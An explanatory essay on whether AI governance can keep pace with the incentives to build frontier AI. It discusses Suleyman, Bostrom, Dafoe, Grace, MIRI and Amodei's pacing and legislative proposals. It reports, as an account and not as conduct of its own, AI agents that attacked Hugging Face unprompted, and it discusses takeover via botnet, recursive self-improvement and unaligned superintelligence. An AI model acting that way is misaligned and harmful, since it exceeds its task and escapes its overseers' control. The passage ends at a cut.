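# Can containment keep up with the incentives that drive technology? The race between AI capability and governance

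## The question and its terms

A handful of companies, most of them American, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. By late 2026 the heads of the leading companies were publicly calling for slower development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did so in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. On 30 November Amodei outlined legislation. Hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people, in *People must remain in control of the future*.

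The companies kept competing anyway. Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on 18 November. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) placed it third on an index of general ability, behind models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's shares began trading the next day, after a stock offering that raised $81 billion, which Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) calls the largest on record. Altman and Brockman saw no conflict between competition and common standards. According to OpenAI's statement, developers "must continue to compete commercially and nationally" while they work out those standards. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there was still no new law, as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, pointed out.

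An older question underlies this one: can attempts to contain powerful technologies keep up with the incentives to build them? An incentive is anything that makes an actor expect to gain by developing or deploying a technology, or to lose by abstaining. For AI, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed competition at home and abroad and the profit motive among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. Many people believe that such incentives will always outpace efforts at containment.

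### Three claims that people run together

That belief usually contains three separate claims:

- The incentive claim: whether anyone builds a technology depends on what the builders stand to gain or lose, so if the prize is large enough, someone will build it.
- The speed claim: capabilities improve faster than the rules that govern them.
- The spread claim: once a technology exists, it passes into more and more hands, and nobody can call it back.

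These ideas merge easily, as in a short passage from 2023. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever argued that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be risky and difficult. They gave three reasons: the upsides are tremendous (incentives), the cost of building it falls every year while the number of builders grows fast (spread), and the technology is "inherently part of the technological path we are on" (closer to a claim about fate).

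Nuclear weapons show why it helps to keep the claims separate. The United States built the bomb during a war, partly from fear that Germany would have it first, which fits the incentive claim. The spread claim fits much less well, since fewer than ten states have the weapon some eighty years later. Industry had sold CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, around the world before any government restricted them, so the rules did come late, but governments then eliminated most CFCs. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI business, attributes this partly to cheaper and safer substitutes in an extract from his book *The Coming Wave* (Suleyman (2023), in *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*). The spread claim can also hold where the speed claim fails. A thief who copies an AI model's files breaks laws that are decades old, so slow legislation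 is not the problem, but no court can recall the copies.

The claim that "incentives decide" is weaker than it may sound, because incentives can also discourage people from building a technology. Suleyman notes that chemical weapons offer limited advantages and many downsides, which makes them easier to refuse than AI. The conclusion that "someone will always build it" follows only if incentives nearly always favour building powerful technologies.

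The incentive claim also differs from technological determinism, with which critics sometimes confuse it. The historian Merritt Roe Smith, quoted by Adam Thierer on the policy blog Technology Liberation Front, describes hard determinism as the view that technology develops as "an autonomous force, completely independent of social constraints". Someone who holds the incentive claim believes nearly the reverse, that builders respond to rewards and fears and would build other things if the rewards were different. The claim is compatible with what Smith calls soft determinism, the view that technology drives social change but also responds to social pressure. Thierer thinks hard determinism cannot be right because history offers too many counterexamples.

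### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Scholars of law and technology call the claim that technology outpaces governance the pacing problem. Larry Downes gave an early version in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), quoted by Technology Liberation Front: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Downes largely welcomed this, but most of the scholars who took up the idea did not. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) describe a gap that is widening because science and technology are speeding up while the mechanisms of oversight have become slower. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, Marchant calls for more adaptive governance, not simply faster legislation. He says twenty-year statutes for a technology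 nobody yet understands would be obsolete in six months.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree.

The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that people cannot predict a technology's social effects early in its life, and by the time they discover the bad ones, the technology is so much a part of the economy that changing it is expensive, difficult and slow. As quoted by Technology Liberation Front, Collingridge wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

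Collingridge's dilemma seems distinct from the pacing problem, though Thierer treats it as more or less a restatement. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face the dilemma, because its members would not know what to forbid in a technology's early years. The remedies also differ. Faster or more flexible institutions help with the pacing problem, while the dilemma requires either better foresight or some way to keep a technology easy to change for longer.

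Both halves of the dilemma apply to AI. Amodei argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, and researchers would have learned little from them about alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend). He likens it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks the models of 2026 are the first to offer enough to study. By then, however, AI was already writing most of the code at the major AI companies, according to Amodei, and a company that works this way cannot easily go back.

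### Containment, restraint, halt and pacing

Suleyman defines containment as "an interlocking set of technical, social, and legal mechanisms constraining and controlling technology". He means guardrails at many levels, strong enough in theory to stop a runaway catastrophe, and not a sealed box, except perhaps for rogue malware or pathogens. So containment in his sense can succeed even if millions of people use the technology every day. Restraint, a halt and pacing are narrower policies, each with different criteria for success.

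Restraint is an actor's decision not to develop or deploy a technology that it could build and that promises an advantage. A state that gives up a weapon it never had much use for has shown little restraint, so the abandonment of chemical weapons is a weaker precedent than it first appears. Containment by restraint succeeds if the actors who could build a technology keep choosing not to for as long as it promises an advantage.

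A halt is an enforced stop to building more capable models, either for a set time or until certain conditions are met. People can keep using existing models. A halt succeeds if nobody trains a more capable model before it ends and, where it depends on conditions, if those conditions are met.

Whether AI development should stop depends a good deal on who would stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely (if he came to think otherwise, he writes, Anthropic would stop). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the point about authoritarian states appears to apply to a pause by America or Anthropic alone.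 He asks Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. A person could consistently think a joint pause desirable and a one-sided pause foolish.

Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safeguards can keep up. The term is easily confused with the "pacing problem", which is the lag that pacing is meant to fix. Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Pacing succeeds only if each safeguard is ready before the capability that makes it necessary, so even halving the speed of capability growth would fail if nobody did the safety work.

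### Why rules need not move as fast as technology

AI capability can advance faster than governance without containment failing. Regulators have to rewrite a rule every time the technology changes only if the rule describes the technology in detail, and some rules do not.

A government can instead control a bottleneck, meaning something every builder needs and only a few suppliers can provide. It then does not have to move as fast as the builders. Suleyman points to computer chips, which require highly concentrated materials, machines and knowledge, and he thinks this helps containment in the near term. However, a bottleneck lasts only until somebody finds a way round it.

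Or a government can set a threshold in advance and require something of anyone about to cross it. OpenAI's statement proposes that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they exceed each successive level of capability. Amodei wants a law that would let the authorities block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gives no figures for those levels. Legislators can write a threshold rule years before it applies. But someone has to know which level is dangerous and be able to tell when a model is near it, which raises Collingridge's dilemma again. Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests, and they concede that applying such standards will take judgment.

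### How companies make and run a frontier model

Where the bottlenecks might be depends on how AI models are made. A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights. It begins with pretraining, the most expensive and time-consuming stage according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A language model's weights start out as random numbers. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). The training software compares the prediction with the real text, then adjusts every weight slightly to make the right answer more likely. This process covers trillions of tokens. Developers usually then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring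 attempts more likely.

Running the finished model is called inference. The weights stay fixed, and the computer uses them to produce an answer one token at a time.

Engineers measure all this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), single calculations such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb for a model with *N* weights and *D* tokens of training text is:

- pretraining takes about 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP in total;
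- inference takes about 2 × *N* FLOP for each token.

Suppose a developer trains a hypothetical model with, in round numbers, one trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens. Pretraining takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A single copy producing 100 tokens a second, close to the speed Artificial Analysis measured for Gemini 4 Neon, would have to run for about 19,000 years to use as much compute.

No developer can wait that long, so thousands of chips have to share the training. If each chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, finishing in 90 days takes about 31,000 chips, wired together to exchange results constantly. Running one copy mainly requires enough memory to hold the weights. At one byte per weight, the weights take up a terabyte, which fits on ten or a dozen chips with 100 gigabytes each. Serving millions of customers takes many copies, though, and a company may well use more chips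 for inference overall than for training.

This imbalance affects both how AI can be controlled and how it spreads. Training a frontier model requires a large, expensive installation that is hard to hide, but the result is a file that, in this example, would fit on a portable hard drive. Anyone who obtains the file, through publication or theft, can skip the training and needs only the dozen chips to run the model. As part of an effort to protect the weights, Anthropic now requires its most sensitive models to be trained and run on computing clusters with tightly restricted access, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

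### Recursive self-improvement

The 31,000 chips that trained the model could run two or three thousand copies of it, and a developer can use those copies to work on the next model. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. In its full form, an AI repeatedly improves its own code, design and training process and produces its successor with no human involvement. Diario TI notes that Amodei distinguishes this full form from using AI as an aid in development, which companies already do. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he wrote that models could not yet build their successors on their own in November 2026 but might become able to "in the near future".

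So far, the pace of AI has depended partly on how quickly human researchers can think, write code and understand their results. Full recursive self-improvement would remove that limit for AI development but not for legislators, which could greatly change the claim about speed.

Amodei proposes requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a much more capable model before using it to advance the next ones. A competent agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a shorter wait of 14 days from the end of training. Mynavi News reports that during this period Anthropic's staff may still use a model for security and safety research once they have confirmed that it is safe to use internally. Because the wait starts at an event the developer can identify, legislators would not need to revise the rule for every new model, but they would have to define "much more capable".

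## The case that incentives will win

Suleyman is probably the best-known defender of the view that incentives will overwhelm containment, though he hopes he is wrong. He makes the case in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, which covers AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of living things). Nick Bostrom and Allan Dafoe reach similar conclusions on more theoretical grounds. The three arguments rest on different premises, so refuting one may not refute the others.

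### Suleyman's argument

In *The Coming Wave*, Bhaskar and Suleyman describe technologies as waves that start with a few precarious experiments, become cheaper and better, and end up in use almost everywhere. They call this proliferation "the default". Suleyman counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies that spread across the globe, according to a review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly by Brad Worley, a US Air Force captain. Attempts to stop the spread have mostly failed, and one of Suleyman's examples is the Ottoman Empire's attempt to restrict printing.

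Inventors have little say in what happens to their inventions. *From the Page* (Suleyman, 2025), a book excerpt, gives the example of Thomas Edison, who meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind. He was horrified when most people just wanted to play music.

Suleyman expects the new technologies to be harder to contain than the old ones because of four features, which SuperSummary's *The Coming Wave*, a study guide, lists with his examples:

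- They are general. Gato, an early DeepMind system, could perform 600 different tasks. A government that bans a single-purpose technology loses one benefit, but banning a general one means giving up thousands.
- Their impact is asymmetric, meaning that a few people with cheap equipment can do great damage. In 2022 Ukrainian volunteers attacked Russian vehicles and a supply base with drones carrying small explosives. Containment can therefore fail even if nearly everyone complies.
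- They evolve fast, so rules and defences go out of date.
- They are increasingly autonomous. Controlling the people who use a system is not enough if the system can act without their approval.

Suleyman then lists five incentives: state rivalry, the open culture of research, profit, the need to solve global problems, and ego. His example of rivalry is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. After it beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in China, the Chinese government announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Researchers publish because they want citations, and anyone can read their papers. Suleyman calls profit "perhaps the most persistent, entrenched, dispersed incentive of all". People also hope that new technologies will help with food shortages and climate change. Scientists want glory too, a motive he thinks others underrate.

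The argument depends largely on the number of these incentives. A government that taxed away all the profits from AI would still face rival states, ambitious scientists and patients hoping for new drugs. Suleyman doubts that regulation alone is enough, because it does not stop accidents or determined criminals, make up for the money that companies would forgo, or remove a state's strategic reasons to build. He says that "advantage and control point in opposing directions" for states, which want both to control AI and to own the best of it.

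All five incentives favour building AI, but they don't all favour spreading it. A company seeking profit has a reason to keep its methods secret, and a state seeking an advantage has a reason to keep the technology from its rivals. So Suleyman's list supports the incentive claim better than the spread claim, which depends more on falling costs, publication and theft.

### "Not possible", yet necessary

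The book's first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and its second to last "Containment Must Be Possible". Bhaskar and Suleyman say it must be possible because they fear that otherwise either runaway development will end in catastrophe, or a surveillance state will prevent the catastrophe by taking away people's freedom.

Worley complains that the book undermines its own plea by showing how often containment has failed. But the two chapter titles are compatible if "not possible" means "not possible while incentives stay as they are", and there are good reasons to read Suleyman this way. He writes that containment is not possible "on the face of it", and he asks for "a completely new set of incentives for all parties". He also thinks people can slow the wave in places and for a while, as Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs note in *AI's Wave* in Issues in Science and Technology. On this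 reading, Suleyman believes incentives will win unless somebody changes them.

In the *From the Page* excerpt, Suleyman defines containment as the ability to control, limit and, if need be, close down a technology at any stage. That is much more demanding than guardrails strong enough to stop a catastrophe, which makes it easier to defend the claim that containment is "impossible".

The need for containment is no evidence that anyone can achieve it. Mitcham and Fuchs find many of the book's proposals naive, including an Apollo programme for AI safety. They borrow the economist Richard Nelson's point that putting a man on the moon was a very different kind of problem from raising people out of poverty, and argue that an international safety programme would be more like raising people out of poverty.

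### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Bostrom (2009) makes a much less detailed but much further-reaching claim, which he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. He conjectures that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development efforts "effectively cease".

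The argument that incentives will win doesn't require anyone to want a particular technology very much. If governments give one field very little money, research elsewhere still improves instruments and general understanding. Eventually somebody reaches the same capability by another route, or the neglected route becomes so easy that it takes very little effort. Funding decisions then affect when capabilities arrive, and in what order, but not which ones arrive.

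Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach even with indefinite effort, or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continues. Permanent restraint would be an example of the second, so the conjecture assumes that such restraint will fail without independently proving it.

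A simple calculation shows why someone might assume that incentives will win. Suppose *n* actors could build a technology, and each refuses with probability *p* in any given decade, independently of the others. The chance that nobody builds it in *t* decades is *p* raised to the power *n* × *t*. With ten actors and a 95% chance of refusal, that chance is about 60% over one decade and 8% over five. It approaches zero over time.

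The inputs are invented, but they help show what governments would have to change. Controlling a bottleneck reduces the number of actors. Penalties and good substitutes make refusal more likely. An agreement with inspections links states' decisions, so that one state's refusal gives others a reason to refuse. If these measures keep improving, the chance of a breach can shrink fast enough that the cumulative chance never approaches certainty. Falling costs raise the chance of a breach by adding actors.

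Bostrom's conjecture includes no timeline, so it could be true even if a treaty delayed some capability by a century. Someone who wants a few more years for safety research can therefore accept it. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability does not imply using it.

### Dafoe's selection argument

Dafoe, a political scientist who went on to work at Google DeepMind, tries to explain why refusal tends not to last. He developed the argument in "On Technological Determinism" (2015) and restated it ten years later in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization. He accepts the old reply to determinists that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody to do anything, but adds that it is "military economic competition that forces us through".

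The process resembles natural selection. One group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger. Its neighbours can ignore the technology for a while, but eventually they adopt it or lose resources to the group that did. After enough rounds, the surviving societies are mostly adopters, whether or not their members liked the result. Dafoe mentions the agricultural revolution, which probably made the median person less healthy and worse off for a very long time. Its spread would be hard to explain if history were simply the sum of what people try to achieve.

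The argument needs at least four premises:

- Several independent groups compete, and no authority above them can enforce a common refusal.
- The technology gives its adopters an advantage that outweighs its costs to them.
- The adopters can use this advantage to pressure or displace those who abstain.
- The pressure arrives before the abstainers find another defence.

Bostrom has described what happens without the first premise. In a shorter essay, also called *The Future of Humanity*, he notes that in the past a country that stopped its own growth would eventually fall behind others, which could then invade it or force it to reform. He contrasts this with a "singleton", a world order with only one independent agent at the highest level. A singleton could abandon a technology without being overtaken, because it would have no outside competitor. He warns that a singleton might also increase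 some risks.

The third and fourth premises don't always hold either. Most states have survived for eighty years without nuclear weapons, partly under the protection of allies that have them, so a state can forgo even a decisive weapon and survive.

The second premise is the most doubtful for frontier AI. If a model escapes its developer's control, the developer may gain nothing from having built it first, and competition would in principle favour cautious developers. But a developer who wrongly expects an advantage will still build. Competition can select against that mistake only after it has happened, and if the result is a global catastrophe, no cautious group survives to benefit.

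### Suleyman's nine questions

Suleyman offers nine questions for judging how easily people could contain a technology. He asks whether it:

1. has general or specific uses;
2. is moving from atoms to bits (from physical things to information);
3. is getting cheaper and simpler;
4. has viable alternatives;
5. lets a small actor have a large impact;
6. can operate without oversight;
7. gives states a large strategic advantage;
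8. favours offence or defence;
9. faces shortages of materials, skills or engineering capacity.

The abilities of today's best AI models are becoming cheaper, while staying at the frontier is becoming more expensive. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Dafoe co-wrote, estimates that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four each year. At a fourfold annual fall, a job that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years. The report also states that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, while investment in hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

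Suleyman answers only some of the questions for these three cases. He says, for instance, that nuclear weapons have only one purpose. The other entries are rough judgements.

| Question | Nuclear weapons | CFCs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| General or specific? | Specific | Fairly specific: cooling, sprays, foams, solvents | General |
| Atoms or bits? | Mostly atoms | Atoms | The model is a file; training needs physical chips and power |
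| Falling cost? | Slow, with large plants still necessary | Already cheap | Fast for a given ability, but rising costs at the frontier |
| Substitutes? | Partial: conventional forces, an ally's protection | Yes | Narrow systems for some tasks, none for the full range |
| Asymmetric impact? | Huge damage per weapon, but mainly in the hands of states | Little: harm builds up from many users | High, for example in cyberattacks |
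| Autonomous? | No | No | Increasingly |
| Strategic advantage? | Very large | Negligible | Very large |
| Offence or defence? | Offence, though the threat of retaliation deters | Neither | Both, with an uncertain balance |
| Resource constraints? | Strong: enriched uranium or plutonium | Weak | Strong for training, weaker for running a copy |

AI looks hard to contain in nearly every row, and the clearest exception is the physical resources that training requires. But adding up the rows would be misleading, because one favourable answer seems to have outweighed several unfavourable ones for both nuclear weapons and CFCs. Nuclear weapons offer an enormous strategic advantage, but the difficulty of obtaining the material has helped keep the number of nuclear states small. CFCs were cheap and easy to make, but the availability of substitutes offset this. Frontier AI could follow the nuclear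 pattern if chips remained as hard to obtain as plutonium, but copying a trained model requires no new training run.

Suleyman also doesn't weight the nine questions, and he chose them knowing how the older cases had turned out. With nine questions and only two known successes, there are many ways to explain those successes, so a poor score for AI is a reason for concern but a weak forecast.

### Hindsight

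Suleyman's historical evidence has a similar problem. A list of 24 technologies that spread around the world cannot show how often technologies spread, because it includes only those that did. To estimate that rate, someone would also have to count the inventions that people abandoned, restricted or never pursued, and many of these left few traces.

Social constructivist historians and sociologists who looked more closely at technology found dead ends, detours and competing visions. They concluded that nothing had fixed the shape of the bicycle or the aeroplane in advance. Mitcham and Fuchs say that professional historians of technology would find the wave metaphor simplistic.

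Dafoe replies that the constructivists' methods suit small-scale questions. Interviews and close studies of decisions can explain why one design beat another, but they are poorly suited to explaining why, over long periods, transport gets faster and the number of transistors on a chip grows so predictably. Both sides could be right at different scales. The bicycle might have taken a different shape, for example, even if some fast personal vehicle was bound to arrive. The larger scale matters more for containment, because a different AI design would be little help if every workable design had the same dangerous abilities.

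This is a good reply to the bicycle example, but long trends can stall too. Airline passengers have flown no faster since Concorde retired in 2003, because few people would pay enough for the speed. That fits the idea that incentives decide what people build, but it counts against the idea that incentives always favour more capability. Bostrom doesn't make that second claim. He says his view is consistent with a re-run of history in which no Industrial Revolution takes place.

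### Who makes the incentives

Incentives also depend partly on policy. Governments decide who pays when an AI system causes harm, which research gets public money and which products companies may sell. *The Coming Wave*, a review by Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) in the American military journal Joint Force Quarterly, extends this point to rivalry between states. Khooshabeh and Underwood accept that competition follows from a world of sovereign nation-states, but they say this "follows from a choice we are free to make" and that people could choose détente and cooperation instead.

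A defender of Suleyman can answer that no one in particular makes the choice. A state that changes its own incentives still has rivals, so Dafoe's argument also applies to governments. Suleyman writes that when people say "we" can fix the problems of technology, "there is no functional 'we' here", and he proposes that people build one. Khooshabeh and Underwood concede that states would have to give up some sovereignty for the cooperation they want.

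Governments can change some incentives much more easily than others. A single government can reduce the profit from a dangerous product for every company that sells in its market, including foreign ones. It can also fund narrower tools for medicine or climate research, which would weaken the argument that only general AI can solve problems in those fields. It has far less influence over a rival's military plans. Suleyman describes a similar division in China, with strict rules for civilian technology, including limits on children's gaming, and military development that, Western defence insiders told him, faces no meaningful barriers. Those insiders have rivalries of their own to justify, so their word isn't conclusive.

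The claim that incentives will win is too broad. It is most plausible for rivalry between countries, where no single legislature can change the incentives for both sides.

### A prophecy that can fulfil itself

Of the incentives that drive technology, state rivalry is also the most self-fulfilling. Suleyman observes that countries assume their rivals are already in an arms race, and that this assumption helps start one. If each government builds because it expects the other to, the fact that they end up racing doesn't prove the race was unavoidable.

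Critics also have a political worry, because there seems to be little point in asking voters about a technology that will arrive whatever they decide. Dotson (2015) writes that scholars already recognise this antidemocratic slant in technological determinism, and is interested in how people come to believe a technology is unavoidable. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe describes the same criticism of people who treat human-level AI as certain, which is that such talk deprives citizens of the agency to imagine something else. Believing that someone else will build the technology anyway can also give a company a ready excuse to build it.

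Dafoe replies that people who want to shape history need to know what they can change. Activists who ignore competition may spend years on efforts that competitive pressure cancels out, when the same work elsewhere could have had a lasting effect. This advice is sensible, but it assumes we know which efforts competition will cancel out. In an arms race, that depends partly on what the competitors believe about each other.

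Such a race would not end just because one government stopped believing in it. That government would still have to worry that its rival believes in it, or will exploit a pause. Each side needs evidence about what the other is doing, and needs to know that the other has such evidence too.

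## The case that development can be stopped or slowed

People who want to stop or slow frontier AI can accept most of what Suleyman and Dafoe say about competition and still think the incentives can change. Some want a halt. Others, including the heads of several companies that build frontier AI, reject a halt but think agreements and laws can set the pace of development.

### Builders who misjudge their own interest

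In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), published three weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researcher Katja Grace asked why people who feared that AI would kill everyone so rarely considered not building it. She thought they held slowing AI to a stricter standard than making it safe. They had spent about fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good, godlike machine, yet they dismissed coordination among people as hopelessly ambitious. Grace didn't claim to know which ways of slowing AI would work, but she thought people should start from the guess that it could probably be slowed, and think for a while before giving up.

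She argues that people have no incentive to build a machine that would leave them worse off, so nobody has to restrain them. If an unaligned superintelligence would probably destroy everyone, including its maker, then no "deep economic force" pulls anyone to build it. People might still build it by mistake, but showing them what they stand to lose is easier than paying or forcing them to give up a real benefit.

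The case that development can be stopped or slowed is strongest if the danger is close to certain and developers know it. A developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% might still find the gamble attractive, because it would keep much of the gain and bear only a small part of the loss. It might also expect a rival to take the gamble anyway.

Grace accepts that builders may stay wrong, or may care more about a chance of scientific success than about later harms. Even then, she argues, technologies are surprisingly often delayed or left undeveloped despite strong incentives. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, even though she thinks it would make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid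 it. Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

The penicillin case is weak evidence about AI because it shows that people can overlook a valuable technology for a decade, and nobody is overlooking AI. Genetic modification is a better comparison, although its benefits would take a generation to arrive, whereas a company can start selling a new AI model within weeks.

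Grace also thinks coordination takes more forms than people picture. The whole world coordinates on not eating sand, because almost nobody would gain from it, and hardly anyone wears Victorian dress in the street, because it would look odd. People who think only a world government or extraordinary virtue could hold an agreement together are imagining a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by cheating whatever the others do. For AI, laboratories could adopt shared norms about when to pause, chip makers could be choosier about their customers, and journals could certify a discovery without printing the details. She warns against treating every pressure as infinitely strong, since a rule that misses some dangerous projects still stops others and a temporary delay can last for years.

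Norms like these depend on broad agreement that a technology is dangerous, and there is no such agreement about AI yet. In a later article, *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace (2023) rejected the comparison with an ordinary arms race because the winner might be the AI itself.

### The demand for an international halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, considers the danger close to certain. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so they can't choose what goals the systems end up with. In their view, a system much more intelligent than people would pursue its own aims at people's expense, and nobody would have a chance to correct the mistake. If they are right, it makes no difference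 whether a careful company or a careless one builds such a system first.

MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty the same year. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, bans research towards superintelligence, and tracks AI chips to check compliance. The team admits that governments don't yet have the political will for it.

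A treaty under which both countries stopped would largely answer Amodei's worry about authoritarian states. Its feasibility depends on whether rivals would sign and whether governments could detect a secret training run.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. The ban would outlast MIRI's halt, but it would be narrower, because an American law doesn't bind developers elsewhere and companies could keep improving their models up to the forbidden level. Someone would have to judge, before a training run, whether the resulting model would exceed that level.

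### A request from inside the companies

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google. They say, much as Suleyman would, that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing this automation.

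The employees asked for the ability to slow AI development but did not call for a slowdown. Someone who thought AI should continue at full speed for now could sign the statement, which helps explain why so many people signed it.

One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, valued the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows coordination may be necessary and knows that the others know it too. A company that would slow down if its rivals did has no reason to say so while it believes no other company would. Still, signing required little of the signatories, and their employers remained free to race.

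In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes Daniel Eth, an AI safety researcher, who compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to refusing to attach a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until the driver can switch the engine off. In Eth's reading, pacing would leave today's rate of progress unchanged and only prevent the explosion that might follow once AI builds AI. Amodei went further in September, writing that companies must slow the rate at which they are already improving their models.

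The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, believes the US government could require American companies to pace frontier development today, and that this would take little time to set up. If so, the main domestic obstacle is political. President Trump dismissed the idea of a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

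### Amodei's three steps

Two developments persuaded Amodei to call for pacing in September. AI progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

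He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives outside assessors continuing, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models.
2. Coordination among democracies. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
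3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators matter most for the incentives. A company that suspects its rivals of secretly going faster has good reason to speed up too, and outside evaluators who can see what the rivals are doing could remove that suspicion. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

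Amodei says companies need government help to coordinate because some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to limit production. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants companies to work on voluntary standards in the meantime, since laws take time to pass. He would also keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and act against unauthorised distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs. China would therefore have to accept limits alongside a country that is openly trying to keep it behind.

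Amodei also thinks a company can change its rivals' incentives by example, which he calls a "race to the top". In his second essay, he says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. That seems plausible for practices that job candidates notice and that are easy to adopt, but it seems less likely to persuade a company to give up several months of progress. Amodei concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

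### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei proposed a law that would cover only frontier companies. Diario TI and Mynavi News describe its five principles:

1. Risk assessment. Companies would assess a model's risks when they start to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Testing and audits. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The authorities could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
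3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement: the wait of 60 to 90 days.
5. Pacing: the power to block models whose capabilities outgrow their safeguards.

Adding internal use matters because a model can do harm before any customer has access to it, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A law that covered only products would apply too late to prevent such harm.

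### How a waiting period would slow the loop

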